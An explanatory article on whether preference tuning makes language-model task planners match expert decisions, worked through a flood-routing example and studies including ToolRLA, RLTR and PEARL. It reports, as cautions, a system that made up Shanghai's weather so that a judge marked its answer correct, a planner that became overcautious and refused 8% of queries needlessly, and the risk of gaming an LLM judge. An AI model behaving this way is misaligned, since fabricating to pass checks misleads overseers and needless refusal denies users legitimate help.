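# Whether preference tuning from human feedback makes language-model task planners match expert decisions in specialised domains

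## Task planners, preference tuning and expert agreement

A language-model task planner uses the kind of model that powers chatbots to turn a request in ordinary language into a written plan with a goal, a choice of tools and an ordered list of steps. Researchers have built and tested such planners for disaster response, medicine, law and laboratory science, where a trained person would normally decide what to do.

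Preference tuning is further training on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) describe it as a standard part of language-model development that can lose its benefit outside the subject the judgments came from. The technique was first used on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI describe applying it to general instruction-following to produce InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to judge the outputs, using a screening test for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful text, but not for knowledge of specialised subjects such as floods, fertility treatment or contract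 law.

General preference data consists of judgments made mostly by people without specialist training and mostly about everyday answers. It is an open empirical question whether training on this data brings a planner's decisions closer to an expert's, and the answer depends on what the training optimises.

### One flood request, from words to plan

Suppose heavy rain is moving in, and a county duty officer attaches a file of recent rainfall data and asks which roads ambulances can still use over the next two hours and how fast they can drive. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DisasterBench*, assembled 26 openly available disaster-response tools and wrote 233 planning tasks around them. Four of the tools form a chain that fits the officer's request. The first forecasts rainfall over the coming hours, and the second converts that forecast into the format a flood model accepts. The flood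 model then predicts water depth, and the fourth tool converts depth into traffic speed.

A planner learns about its tools from text. Lambert's *Tool Use & Function Calling* shows the usual format, in which each tool has a name, a description and a list of parameters with their types. The model calls a tool by writing its name with the parameters filled in. The surrounding software runs the tool and inserts the result into the model's text.

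Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, define planning ahead of any action as a function

$$f: (Q, S, T) \rightarrow (P, C)$$

where $Q$ is the request, $S$ the standing instructions, $T$ the set of tools, $P$ a plan in words and $C$ a chain of tool calls. Each call in $C$ consists of a tool, its arguments and a reason for using it. One model often does all of this in a single stretch of text, so the three stages below are mainly a way of locating errors.

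In goal parsing, the planner has to work out that the officer wants future road speeds, for ambulances, within two hours. If it interprets the request as "which roads are flooded now", it may produce a competent plan for analysing satellite images that doesn't answer the officer's question.

A planner might choose the wrong tool because several of the 26 look relevant. For example, it might use one of the two that predict how people move during or after a disaster instead of the one that converts depth to speed. These tools have similar descriptions but take different inputs.

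When writing a plan, the planner must put the steps in the right order and connect them correctly. It can choose sensible tools and still write a plan that cannot run, for example by sending the raw rainfall forecast straight to the flood model. It may also add a step nobody asked for, such as a building-damage assessment.

The evidence suggests that planners go wrong mostly at the later stages. Sun and colleagues tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025, using another language model to grade the plans. When models had to write the whole plan in advance, none misread the goal in more than 8% of cases, but rates of violating stated constraints ranged from 16% to 50%. Chen and colleagues looked for the first step at which a faulty plan departed from the reference plan. Across 14 models and five prompting methods, the first fault was a wrong tool 49% of the time and a wrong input, output or connection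 36% of the time. The rest were mostly surplus steps or plans that stopped early. A misread goal would be counted as a wrong tool because the comparison begins with the steps, so the two studies' findings differ less than they seem to.

Planners also do worse on longer tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the strongest model Chen and colleagues tested, was nearly perfect on one-step tasks but matched the reference on roughly 53–61% of four-step tasks, the same length as the officer's chain.

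### From demonstrations to a reward model

Preference tuning usually starts with a model that already writes sensible plans, and supervised fine-tuning gets it there. People write example plans, and training adjusts the model to reproduce them. Let $x$ be a request, $y$ a plan, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a model with internal weights $\theta$ writes $y$ in response to $x$. Training minimises the loss

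$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the set of demonstrations $D_{\text{demo}}$. The loss is low when the model gives the demonstrated plans high probability. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

Next, the fine-tuned model writes several outputs for the same request, and labellers rank them. Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeller between four and nine outputs at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Each pair becomes a record $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the preferred output and $y_l$ the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Someone who could not write a flood-routing plan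 can still say which of two plans looks better. This is the method's main practical advantage, but it also lets non-specialists' tastes influence a specialist's tool.

To turn comparisons into scores, most systems use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every plan has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that the chance of one plan beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

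$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the judge prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Rearranging the formula gives the reward gap as the logarithm of the odds, $\log(P/(1-P))$. With a gap of 0, the judge is equally likely to prefer either plan. With a gap of 1, the judge prefers the higher-scoring plan about 73% of the time. Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling* that adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a plan is good in absolute terms.

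The reward model $r_\phi$, with weights $\phi$ of its own, is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training fits it to the set of comparisons $D$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

A pair adds about 0.31 to the total loss before averaging when the reward model scores the preferred output 1 point higher than the other, and about 1.31 when the scores are reversed. Training pushes the scores toward the labellers' choices, whatever their reasons.

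The hidden-score assumption simplifies real preferences. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, these drift during labelling, depend on framing, and at high complexity can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. They also have many dimensions, which the reward model compresses into one. For a flood plan, these might include clarity, brevity, caution and technical soundness. A labeller who cannot assess technical soundness will judge the plan on the other dimensions.

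### Optimising the planner against the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the reward model as a stand-in for the labellers. The planner writes plans, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the planner toward higher scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

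The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the planner as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The penalty is zero when the tuned model behaves identically to the original, and the weight $\beta$ sets how strongly moving away is penalised. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on outputs similar to those it was trained on, and because the planner may otherwise end up repeating a single high-scoring answer. The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also limits how far any single update can move the model.

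The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The new probability of each plan is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$, the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. A small $\beta$ turns modest differences in reward into large differences in behaviour.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly, because it runs over every possible plan. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, avoids the difficulty. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation above for the reward:

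$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same request, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the planner itself, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Let $h_\theta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log probability of plan $y$ above its value in the reference model. The loss is then

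$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Minimising the loss makes winning plans more likely and losing plans less likely, both relative to the reference model. Pairs that the current planner ranks wrongly get the most weight.

RLHF and DPO share an optimum when the Bradley-Terry assumption holds and the data are ample, but in practice they can produce different results. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in an idealised setting, a DPO update leaves the probability of a good answer unchanged if that answer never appears in the comparisons. Real networks share weights across outputs, so the probabilities of unseen plans do change, but the loss has no term that specifically raises them. If the sampled plans never include the route an experienced dispatcher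 would choose, labellers cannot prefer it.

### GRPO and verifiable rewards

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a cheaper relative of PPO. PPO keeps an extra network in memory to estimate how well the planner should expect to do on each request. GRPO drops that network. It has the planner write a group of $G$ plans for the same request and grades each plan against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \eta}$$

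where $r_i$ is the reward of plan $i$, std is the standard deviation, $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $A_i$ is the plan's advantage. Written for whole plans, the training objective is then

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

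with $\rho_i$ the ratio of the plan's probability under the updated planner to its probability before the update. The clip function holds that ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, which removes the incentive for a large jump. In practice developers apply the formula word-piece by word-piece.

The rewards in GRPO can come from a reward model, in which case GRPO is a form of RLHF, or from an automatic check, in which case they are called verifiable rewards. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) lists compilers, unit tests and formal checkers as examples of such checks. For the flood planner, the check could be a plan validator that returns 1 if every tool receives an input it can accept and 0 otherwise. If one plan in a group of four passes, its advantage is about 1.7 and each of the others gets about −0.6.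 If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

Tidy formatting does not affect a validator's verdict, which is an advantage over a non-specialist judge. However, a validator checks only what someone has managed to write down as a rule, so it would pass the plan that analysed satellite images when the officer wanted a forecast.

### When labellers and experts prefer different plans

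Suppose the flood planner produces two kinds of plan. Plan A is tidy, with four short steps and a ranked list of roads. Plan B is longer and clumsier, but it includes a check on the forecast's uncertainty and a fallback route in case the rain arrives early. General labellers prefer Plan A in 73% of comparisons, while emergency managers favour Plan B.

The reward gap follows from the Bradley-Terry formula: $\log(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$. Set $r(A)=1$ and $r(B)=0$. Before tuning, the planner wrote each plan half the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the exact solution multiplies A's share by $e^{1/0.5} = e^2 \approx 7.39$ and leaves B's alone:

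$$\pi^*(A) = \frac{0.5 \times 7.39}{0.5\times 7.39 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.88$$

The tuned planner writes plan A 88% of the time. Expert agreement, the share of cases in which its plan matches the one the emergency managers endorse, has fallen from 50% to 12%, even though the reward model captured the labellers' preference correctly and the optimiser found the true optimum.

The planner now also favours A more heavily than the labellers did, 88% against 73%, because $\beta$ is 0.5. At $\beta = 1$ the two figures would be equal, and at $\beta = 0.25$ the planner would write A 98% of the time. The penalty still keeps the planner from always writing A, since at $\beta = 0.5$ that would give an objective of about 0.65, against 0.72 at the optimum. DPO on the same comparisons gives the same result, since its loss is lowest when $\beta$ times the change in the log odds equals 1.

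More labels from the same people would not help. Srivastava and Aggarwal model human labelling errors as noise that averages out with more data, and they attribute systematic bias only to AI judges. This seems to underestimate human bias. A preference for tidy plans that most non-specialists share is also systematic, so more comparisons would only make the 73% estimate more precise.

Changing the starting point helps somewhat. If supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations had left the planner writing B 90% of the time, the same preference tuning would have reduced that to about 55%. Using emergency managers as judges would help more. If they favoured B in 73% of comparisons, B would rise to 88% under the same formulas.

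### Three outcomes and how to measure them

The example shows the difference between whether people prefer a plan and whether it agrees with experts. A third outcome is whether the plan works when someone carries it out.

Researchers measure preference with a pairwise win rate, which is how often a judge prefers one system's output to another's. Ouyang and colleagues used labeller preference as their main metric and found that labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. In the flood example, the tuned planner would beat the untuned version about 59% of the time, counting identical plans as half a win, so a developer who looked only at the win rate would report progress.

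The judge is often a language model. Karouzos and colleagues used GPT-5-nano and shuffled the order of the answers so that position would not affect its judgements. On a sample of questions, it agreed with human annotators 62–80% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 69–77% of the time. This supports using the model in place of those annotators, but it doesn't show whether the model or the annotators would agree with a specialist.

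The simplest measure of agreement with experts is accuracy against an expert answer. Chen and colleagues used a strict version, exact match, which counts a plan as correct only if it has the same number of steps as the reference and every tool, input, output and connection is identical. The best model scored 73%. Exact match suits a chain like the flood one, where each tool needs the output of a particular earlier tool. It suits open-ended planning less well, because a sound alternative scores zero. Sun and colleagues instead graded plans against the requirements of the task, so departing from the reference is not in itself an error.

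Raw accuracy misleads when one answer dominates. Say experts would evacuate 10 of 100 districts. A planner that never recommends evacuation agrees with them 90% of the time and is useless. Chance-corrected agreement deals with this, most commonly through Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement one would expect if planner and experts gave each answer at their usual rates but independently of each other. For the planner that never evacuates, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.90 and kappa is 0. A second planner that evacuates 10 districts, 5 of them the right ones, also agrees in 90 cases out of 100. Its $p_e$ is 0.82, so its kappa is 0.44.

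Measuring task success requires running the plan, in a simulator or in the world, and checking whether it achieves the goal. Chen and colleagues do not execute the plans in DisasterBench. Sun and colleagues ran plans for 400 tasks in two simulated environments, and revising the plans according to their planning criteria improved both the plan scores and the execution results for all three models they tried. Plan quality is less closely tied to results in an emergency. The officer may get exactly the plan an expert would have written and find the forecasting server down or a bridge closed, while Plan A may turn out fine because the storm misses the county. Success on a single case is partly luck, so a fair measurement needs many cases, and real disasters provide few. People can also prefer a plan that helps them less, so a high win rate cannot replace running the plans.

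### The ceiling that expert disagreement sets

Disagreement among experts limits how often any planner can match them, however it is trained. Suppose 80% of emergency managers would choose plan B for the officer's request and 20% would choose A. If the answer key comes from one manager picked at random, a planner that always chooses B will match it 80% of the time, and no planner can do better on average. In general, when a share $q$ of experts holds the majority view on a two-way choice, the highest expected agreement rate is $q$.

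Two managers picked at random agree less often than that, with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which here is 68%. This rate of agreement between experts is a reasonable benchmark for a planner, but it is not the maximum. A planner that agreed with experts 75% of the time would exceed it and still fall short of what is attainable.

Disagreement among the people who supply the comparisons also limits how accurately any reward model can predict their choices, as Srivastava and Aggarwal note. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers who had supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%.

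Some researchers use a majority vote of several experts as the answer key. This makes a score of 100% attainable, but it marks as wrong a plan that a sizeable minority of specialists would have endorsed. In Chen and colleagues' study, annotators with backgrounds in remote sensing and disaster management settled ambiguous tasks by discussion and discarded those they could not settle. Scores on the remaining tasks are easier to interpret, but they exclude the requests on which specialists could not agree, which a duty officer cannot discard.

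## Training planners to choose and use tools

Developers have trained tool-using planners on feedback from crowd workers, experts, automatic rules, other language models and the results of running a plan. Human preferences account for only a small part of the reported gains. Training on compliance officers' preferences made one planner's answers safer, and another planner learned where household objects go from crowd workers' preferences. Planners got better at choosing tools and filling in their inputs mainly when training involved comparing their tool calls with reference answers or running those calls.

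### Two early planners

For *OpenAGI*, Ge, Hua and colleagues (2023) built 185 multi-step tasks, such as cleaning up a noisy, blurred, black-and-white photograph and answering a question about it in German. A language model planned which specialised AI models to run and in what order. The "domain experts" in the paper's subtitle are these specialised models, not people. The researchers fine-tuned the planner on 18 human-labelled examples, then applied what they called reinforcement learning from task feedback. They ran each plan, scored the output automatically (for example, by how closely a restored picture resembled the original), and used the score to train the planner.

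Flan-T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, averaged 0.30 after fine-tuning and 0.41 after task feedback. The much larger GPT-3.5 averaged 0.38 with a few worked examples in its prompt. With task feedback, Flan-T5's scores rose on tasks that produce text or make a picture from a description, but fell from 0.75 to 0.66 on the other image tasks. The only human input was the 18 labelled examples, and the reward did not use human preferences.

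Han, McInroe and colleagues (2024) did use people's preferences in *LLM-Personalize*. Their planner, GPT-3.5, directed a simulated robot that tidied misplaced objects in four houses. A program given the right places wrote demonstration plans, and GPT-3.5 learned to imitate them. The planner then tried placements of its own. The researchers kept the plans that put an object in an approved place, fine-tuned the model on those, and repeated the process. Strictly speaking, this isn't preference tuning, because people judged where objects belong and didn't compare plans.

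The researchers scored the planner on the net share of misplaced objects it moved to the right place, so moving objects that were already in place could push the score below zero. Averaged over the test tasks in the four houses, the planner scored −12% before training, 20% after imitation and 30% after two rounds of self-training. Imitation accounted for about three quarters of the gain, partly by teaching GPT-3.5 to write steps the robot could run. In the fourth house, self-training lowered the score from 26% to 20%, though with five test tasks per house, the margins of error are wide.

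The preferences came from *Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022), which collected ten annotations for each pairing of an object with a room and analysed the eight that agreed best. Even among those eight, agreement was only fair to moderate for most of the data. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) notes that different annotators often accept different places for the same object, and its experiments use the most frequent choice to create one consistent user. LLM-Personalize therefore learned a crowd's habits more than any one household's. There are no experts on where strangers keep their belongings, so the result can't show what happens in fields where lay and expert judgments diverge.

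### How ToolRLA scores a tool call

In *ToolRLA*, Liu (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, as a planner for investment advisers, whose work is regulated. More than 80 advisers send it over 1,200 queries a day. It has 20 tools for looking up information such as client holdings, fund profiles and market data, and it must not promise returns or recommend individual stocks. It calls one tool at a time and reads the result before choosing the next step, so it can change course when a call fails.

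Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on 4,200 worked examples. GPT-4 and Claude wrote about 60% of them, advisers and compliance officers wrote about 25% by hand, and the rest came from the logs of an older system. Liu ran every example in a sandbox, a copy of the firm's systems with de-identified data, and removed 18% for using nonexistent tools or malformed inputs.

The next stage is GRPO. The planner makes eight attempts at each of more than 10,000 queries, the sandbox runs them, and a formula scores each attempt:

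$$R = R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{cor}} + R_{\text{eff}} + R_{\text{cpl}}$$

The format reward $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 for well-formed output and 0 otherwise. The efficiency reward $R_{\text{eff}}$ is 1 when the attempt takes no more steps than an annotated best solution, and it falls with each extra step. The compliance term $R_{\text{cpl}}$ is 0, or −10 if the attempt breaks a rule. The correctness reward is a product:

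$$R_{\text{cor}} = S_{\text{name}} \times S_{\text{comp}} \times S_{\text{acc}}$$

Here $S_{\text{name}}$ is 0 if the planner calls a tool that doesn't exist and 1 otherwise, $S_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of required tools that it calls, and $S_{\text{acc}}$ is the accuracy of the parameters measured in the sandbox.

Multiplying the three parts of the score stops good parameters from compensating for a bad tool. Suppose attempt A calls every required tool with correct parameters but also calls an invented one, while attempt B uses only real tools but calls half of the required ones and gets 40% of the parameters right. Averaging the three parts gives A 0.67 and B 0.63, so training would favour A. Multiplying them gives A 0 and B 0.20, so it would favour B.

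The veto applies only to invented tool names, although Liu describes it as a penalty for wrong tool selection. If the flood planner from the previous section calls a real tool that predicts how people move, instead of the one that converts water depth to traffic speed, $S_{\text{name}}$ stays at 1 and $S_{\text{comp}}$ drops to 0.75. With perfect inputs, the plan still scores 0.75 for correctness. Choosing a real but wrong tool brings the score to zero only if the planner calls none of the required tools.

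On Liu's 500 test queries, multiplying the parts of the correctness score led to fewer tool-call errors than adding them (15% versus 22%) and higher task completion (88% versus 80%). A plain success-or-failure reward did about as well as the additive version, with 21% errors and 82% completion, so splitting the reward into parts helped only when Liu multiplied them.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), a separate team at the phone maker Honor, found the same pattern on public benchmarks in *MATCH*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward that gives no credit for a call's inputs unless the tool's name matches the reference call, even if the wrong tool is a real one. The model scored 66.7% on API-Bank, a test of tool calling, against 64.3% with an additive reward and 60.5% with a success-or-failure reward. The size of the benefit appears to depend on the rest of the training, since the lead over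 the additive reward grew from about 2 points to about 7 when training also concentrated on queries near the limit of the model's ability.

### Compliance and the value of each stage

ToolRLA checks compliance in two steps. Fixed text patterns catch stock recommendations and promises of returns, and a small trained classifier checks for subtler problems such as implied forecasts. Breaking a rule subtracts 10 from the reward. The other parts of the reward add up to at most 3, so an otherwise perfect answer that breaks a rule scores −7, below any answer that breaks none. Liu reports that a penalty of 5 was too small, although it would also have ranked every answer that breaks a rule below every answer that doesn't.

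Some problems passed both checks. In one case, an adviser asked whether a client had made any large redemptions recently. The planner correctly reported one of $500,000, then added that the client might be losing confidence in the market and recommended monitoring her emotional state. No rule forbade this, but a compliance officer would object to the speculation.

The last stage, DPO, targets such cases. The planner wrote four to six answers to each of 2,500 sensitive queries, two compliance officers judged them, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed 84% of the time, and Liu attributes their disagreements to real ambiguity about which answers are acceptable. This process produced 2,038 preference pairs. After tuning, the planner answered the same question by reporting only the redemption. An early version of this stage made the planner overcautious, and it refused needlessly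 in 8% of cases. Liu cut the rate to 1.5% by adding about 300 pairs in which a helpful answer beat an overcautious one and by strengthening the constraint that keeps the planner close to the pre-DPO model.

The test results after each stage show where the improvement came from:

| Stage | Tool-call errors | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 55% | 40% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 68% |
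| After GRPO | 15% | 88% |
| After DPO | 14% | 91% |

DPO on the officers' preferences accounts for 1 of the 41 percentage points by which tool errors fell, and for 3 of the 51 by which completion rose. On 500 queries, one point is five queries, a difference that could be due to chance. Liu also attributes the same rise, from 88% to 91%, to retraining on failures collected after launch, so DPO may not have caused even the three-point gain.

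Preferences mattered much more for compliance. The violation rate was 10.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 6.2% after GRPO with the additive reward and 0.8% for the finished system. Liu gives no figure for the multiplicative version before DPO, so the separate effects of the new reward and DPO are unknown. But the additive version had the same compliance penalty, and switching to multiplication affects only correctness, so the officers' preference pairs probably explain most of the final drop. The pairs improved the wording of answers, which comes after goal parsing, tool choice and plan writing.

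Specialists annotated the test queries, so task completion here is fairly close to a measure of agreement with experts. Liu also reports figures from live use, where the new planner replaced an older chain of separate models. Advisers' satisfaction rose from 3.1 to 4.3 out of 5, and the time to handle a consultation fell from 12 minutes to 7. Those figures include the effect of replacing the whole design, and they don't measure whether clients received better advice.

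### Training the planner apart from the rest

Rewarding a planner for its final answer can teach it to make up information. Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, describe a system that had to find the temperature difference between Beijing and Shanghai. It looked up the weather in Beijing, made up the weather in Shanghai and gave an answer that a judge model marked as correct.

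RLTR trains only the planner and leaves another model to write the answer. The planners were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, with web search and code as tools. They first imitated plans written by the larger Qwen3-32B. Reinforcement learning then rewarded complete tool use. Another Qwen model read the query and the sequence of calls and returned 1 if no call was missing or 0 if one was. The reward averaged several of these verdicts. Rules subtracted points for repeated or faulty calls, and a malformed sequence scored −1.

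Li and colleagues compared RLTR with reinforcement learning that rewarded the final answer. On about 500 in-house Chinese queries, the 8B planner's completeness score rose from 69.6% to 82.7% on normal queries and from 44.4% to 54.5% on hard ones. The 1.7B planner gained about 8 points on each. The reported planning gain of 8–12% matches the average gains in percentage points, about 8 for the 1.7B planner and 12 for the 8B planner.

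This comparison favours RLTR because the test used almost the same measure as its training. A larger Qwen model graded the plans for completeness, while the rival system had been trained for something else. A set of 855 factual questions with known answers provides a fairer check. On these, the 8B system improved from 45.2% to 51.6% and the 1.7B system from 40.0% to 45.6%. Better planning also improved the answers, though the gain was smaller.

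People were involved only in validating the reward. They labelled 925 of the system's attempts as correct or incorrect, and the completeness verdict matched their labels 74.6% of the time, against 65.3% for a verdict on the final answer. The 74.6% agreement is modest, because a judge that approved every attempt would have matched the labels at least 70% of the time. That minimum comes from combining the accuracy with the reported F1 score of 84.6%, which penalises both wrongly approved and wrongly rejected attempts. Together they imply that people marked at least 70% of the attempts as correct. The validation also used a larger judge than the one that supplied the training rewards.

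Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, separated the planner from the executor, the model that makes the tool calls. The planner, based on Qwen2.5-7B, writes the whole chain before any tool runs. The executor, which has practised on each tool for up to ten rounds, fills in the inputs. GRPO trains the planner with a reward that compares its plan $P$, which has $n$ steps, with a reference plan of $m$ steps:

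$$R(P) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,m)} \mathbb{1}[\tau_i = \tau_i^*]$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\tau_i = \tau_i^*]$ is 1 when step $i$ uses the same tool as step $i$ of the reference, and 0 otherwise. A four-step flood plan with one wrong tool scores 0.75. But if the planner adds a harmless check at the start and then follows the reference exactly, every later tool is one place out and the plan scores 0. Adding the same check at the end does not lower the score, even though Wang and colleagues say the reward penalises plans that are too long.

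On ToolHop, a set of 995 questions that need about four tool calls each, PEARL answered 56.5% correctly. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.8% untrained and 46.2% after supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 49.0%. When GPT-4o carried out PEARL's plans, its score rose to 55.5%, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the plans. PEARL scored only 23.4% when it was rewarded for the final result alone, without step-by-step feedback. Without the executor's practice, success fell to 33.9% and the share of failed calls rose from 3.8% to 24.1%.

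PEARL requires a reference plan for every training query and counts any other order of tools as wrong. RLTR needs no reference plans and can accept several sound ones, but a language model judges them, so the planner may learn to produce plans that score well even though a specialist would find them incomplete. Neither method used human preferences, and both mainly improved tool choice and plan writing.

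### Asking what the user wants

When a planner is trained against reference tool calls, a misread goal just shows up as a wrong tool. Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) worked on goal parsing more directly in *ADAPT* by training a household planner to ask questions. A request such as "prepare an omelet" leaves out whether the user wants butter or oil. The flood planner would face a similar gap if the duty officer forgot to mention that the roads were for ambulances.

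Reflection-DPO uses a teacher model that has access to a simulated user's preferences and a student planner that doesn't. Where the two choose different actions, the student generates a question that might have helped. The question enters the training data if it makes the teacher's action sufficiently more likely under the student model. If the teacher's action is already the more likely of the two under the student model, that action enters the data instead. DPO then trains the student on these choices.

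The tuned planner satisfied the preferences of users not included in its training 8.6% more often than the untrained model and 6.1% more often than a model prompted to reason step by step. The researchers wrote the preferences of the 16 simulated users by hand, and a language model answered for the users, so the planner learned to find out what people want without any real person judging its behaviour.

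### How much human preferences contributed

In the table, "points" are percentage points on each study's own test.

| Study and system | Source of the training signal | What it mainly improved | Gain from human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, OpenAGI | 18 human-labelled examples, then automatic scores of results | Tool choice and plan writing | None |
| Han and colleagues, LLM-Personalize | Crowd workers' views on where objects belong | Goal parsing and plan writing | About 10 of 42 points from self-training; the same views shaped the demonstrations |
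| Liu, ToolRLA | Model-written and expert examples, sandbox results and rules, then compliance officers | Tool choice and inputs; later, wording | At most 3 of 51 points on completion; probably most of the final drop in violations |
| Li and colleagues, RLTR | A language-model judge and rules | Tool choice and plan writing | None |
| Wang and colleagues, PEARL | Reference tool chains | Tool choice and plan writing | None |
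| Patel and colleagues, Reflection-DPO | A teacher model and simulated users | Goal parsing | None |

Human preferences therefore helped with goal parsing and plan writing in one household system, where correctness is a matter of taste. None of these studies shows a clear improvement in tool choice that came from people's preferences. However, several of the starting models, including GPT-3.5, had already gone through general preference tuning, and none of the studies tested a version without it, so its effect was not measured.

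Training a planner on preference pairs with DPO can also make its plans safer but less similar to reference plans. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, paired safe household plans with dangerous variants written by a language model, such as one that leaves the stove on. People's only role was to screen out weak pairs. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary DPO raised the share of safe plans from 78.6% with supervised fine-tuning to 82.0%, but textual overlap with reference plans fell from 54.4% to 47.2%. A modified method that gave less weight to the steps shared by both plans in a pair reached 86.4% safety and kept the overlap at 53.1%.

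General preference data seems especially weak at teaching tool use. In *ToolRM* (2025), Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues at IBM built a test of 1,500 requests, each with a correct and an incorrect tool call. The most common fault was a wrong parameter value, such as 5 players instead of 6. Most of the eight reward models they tried struggled to recognise the correct call, despite scoring well on general benchmarks. Large language models acting as judges picked the correct call more than 80% of the time. IBM's own reward models did best, after training on 180,000 examples, each pairing a reference call with a faulty one from another model.

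Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba and several universities, took a similar approach in *One Model to Critique Them All*. They built 30,000 preference pairs by scoring each tool call against a reference answer, with no credit for inputs when the tool was wrong. The small reward models they trained on these pairs outperformed Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3 at choosing the better call. Both teams kept the pairwise format of preference tuning but used reference answers instead of human judgments to determine which call was better.

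## Whether the plans people prefer are the plans that help

Preference tuning relies on people being able to tell which of two plans is better by reading them. When researchers tested this on plans that people then carried out themselves, the readers' choices were barely more accurate than chance. Other studies suggest that people judge least accurately when they cannot check what they read.

### The Planorama experiment

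Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, built a website called Planorama, where 126 users worked through 300 questions with help from model-written plans. Half were multi-step maths problems, and half were trivia questions that combine several facts, such as which country invented the sport that the Auckland Aces play. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o had got wrong without a plan. For each question, one of four language models wrote two plans of about three steps each. The researchers told the model to make the plans differ in strategy, detail and length, and not to give away any answers.

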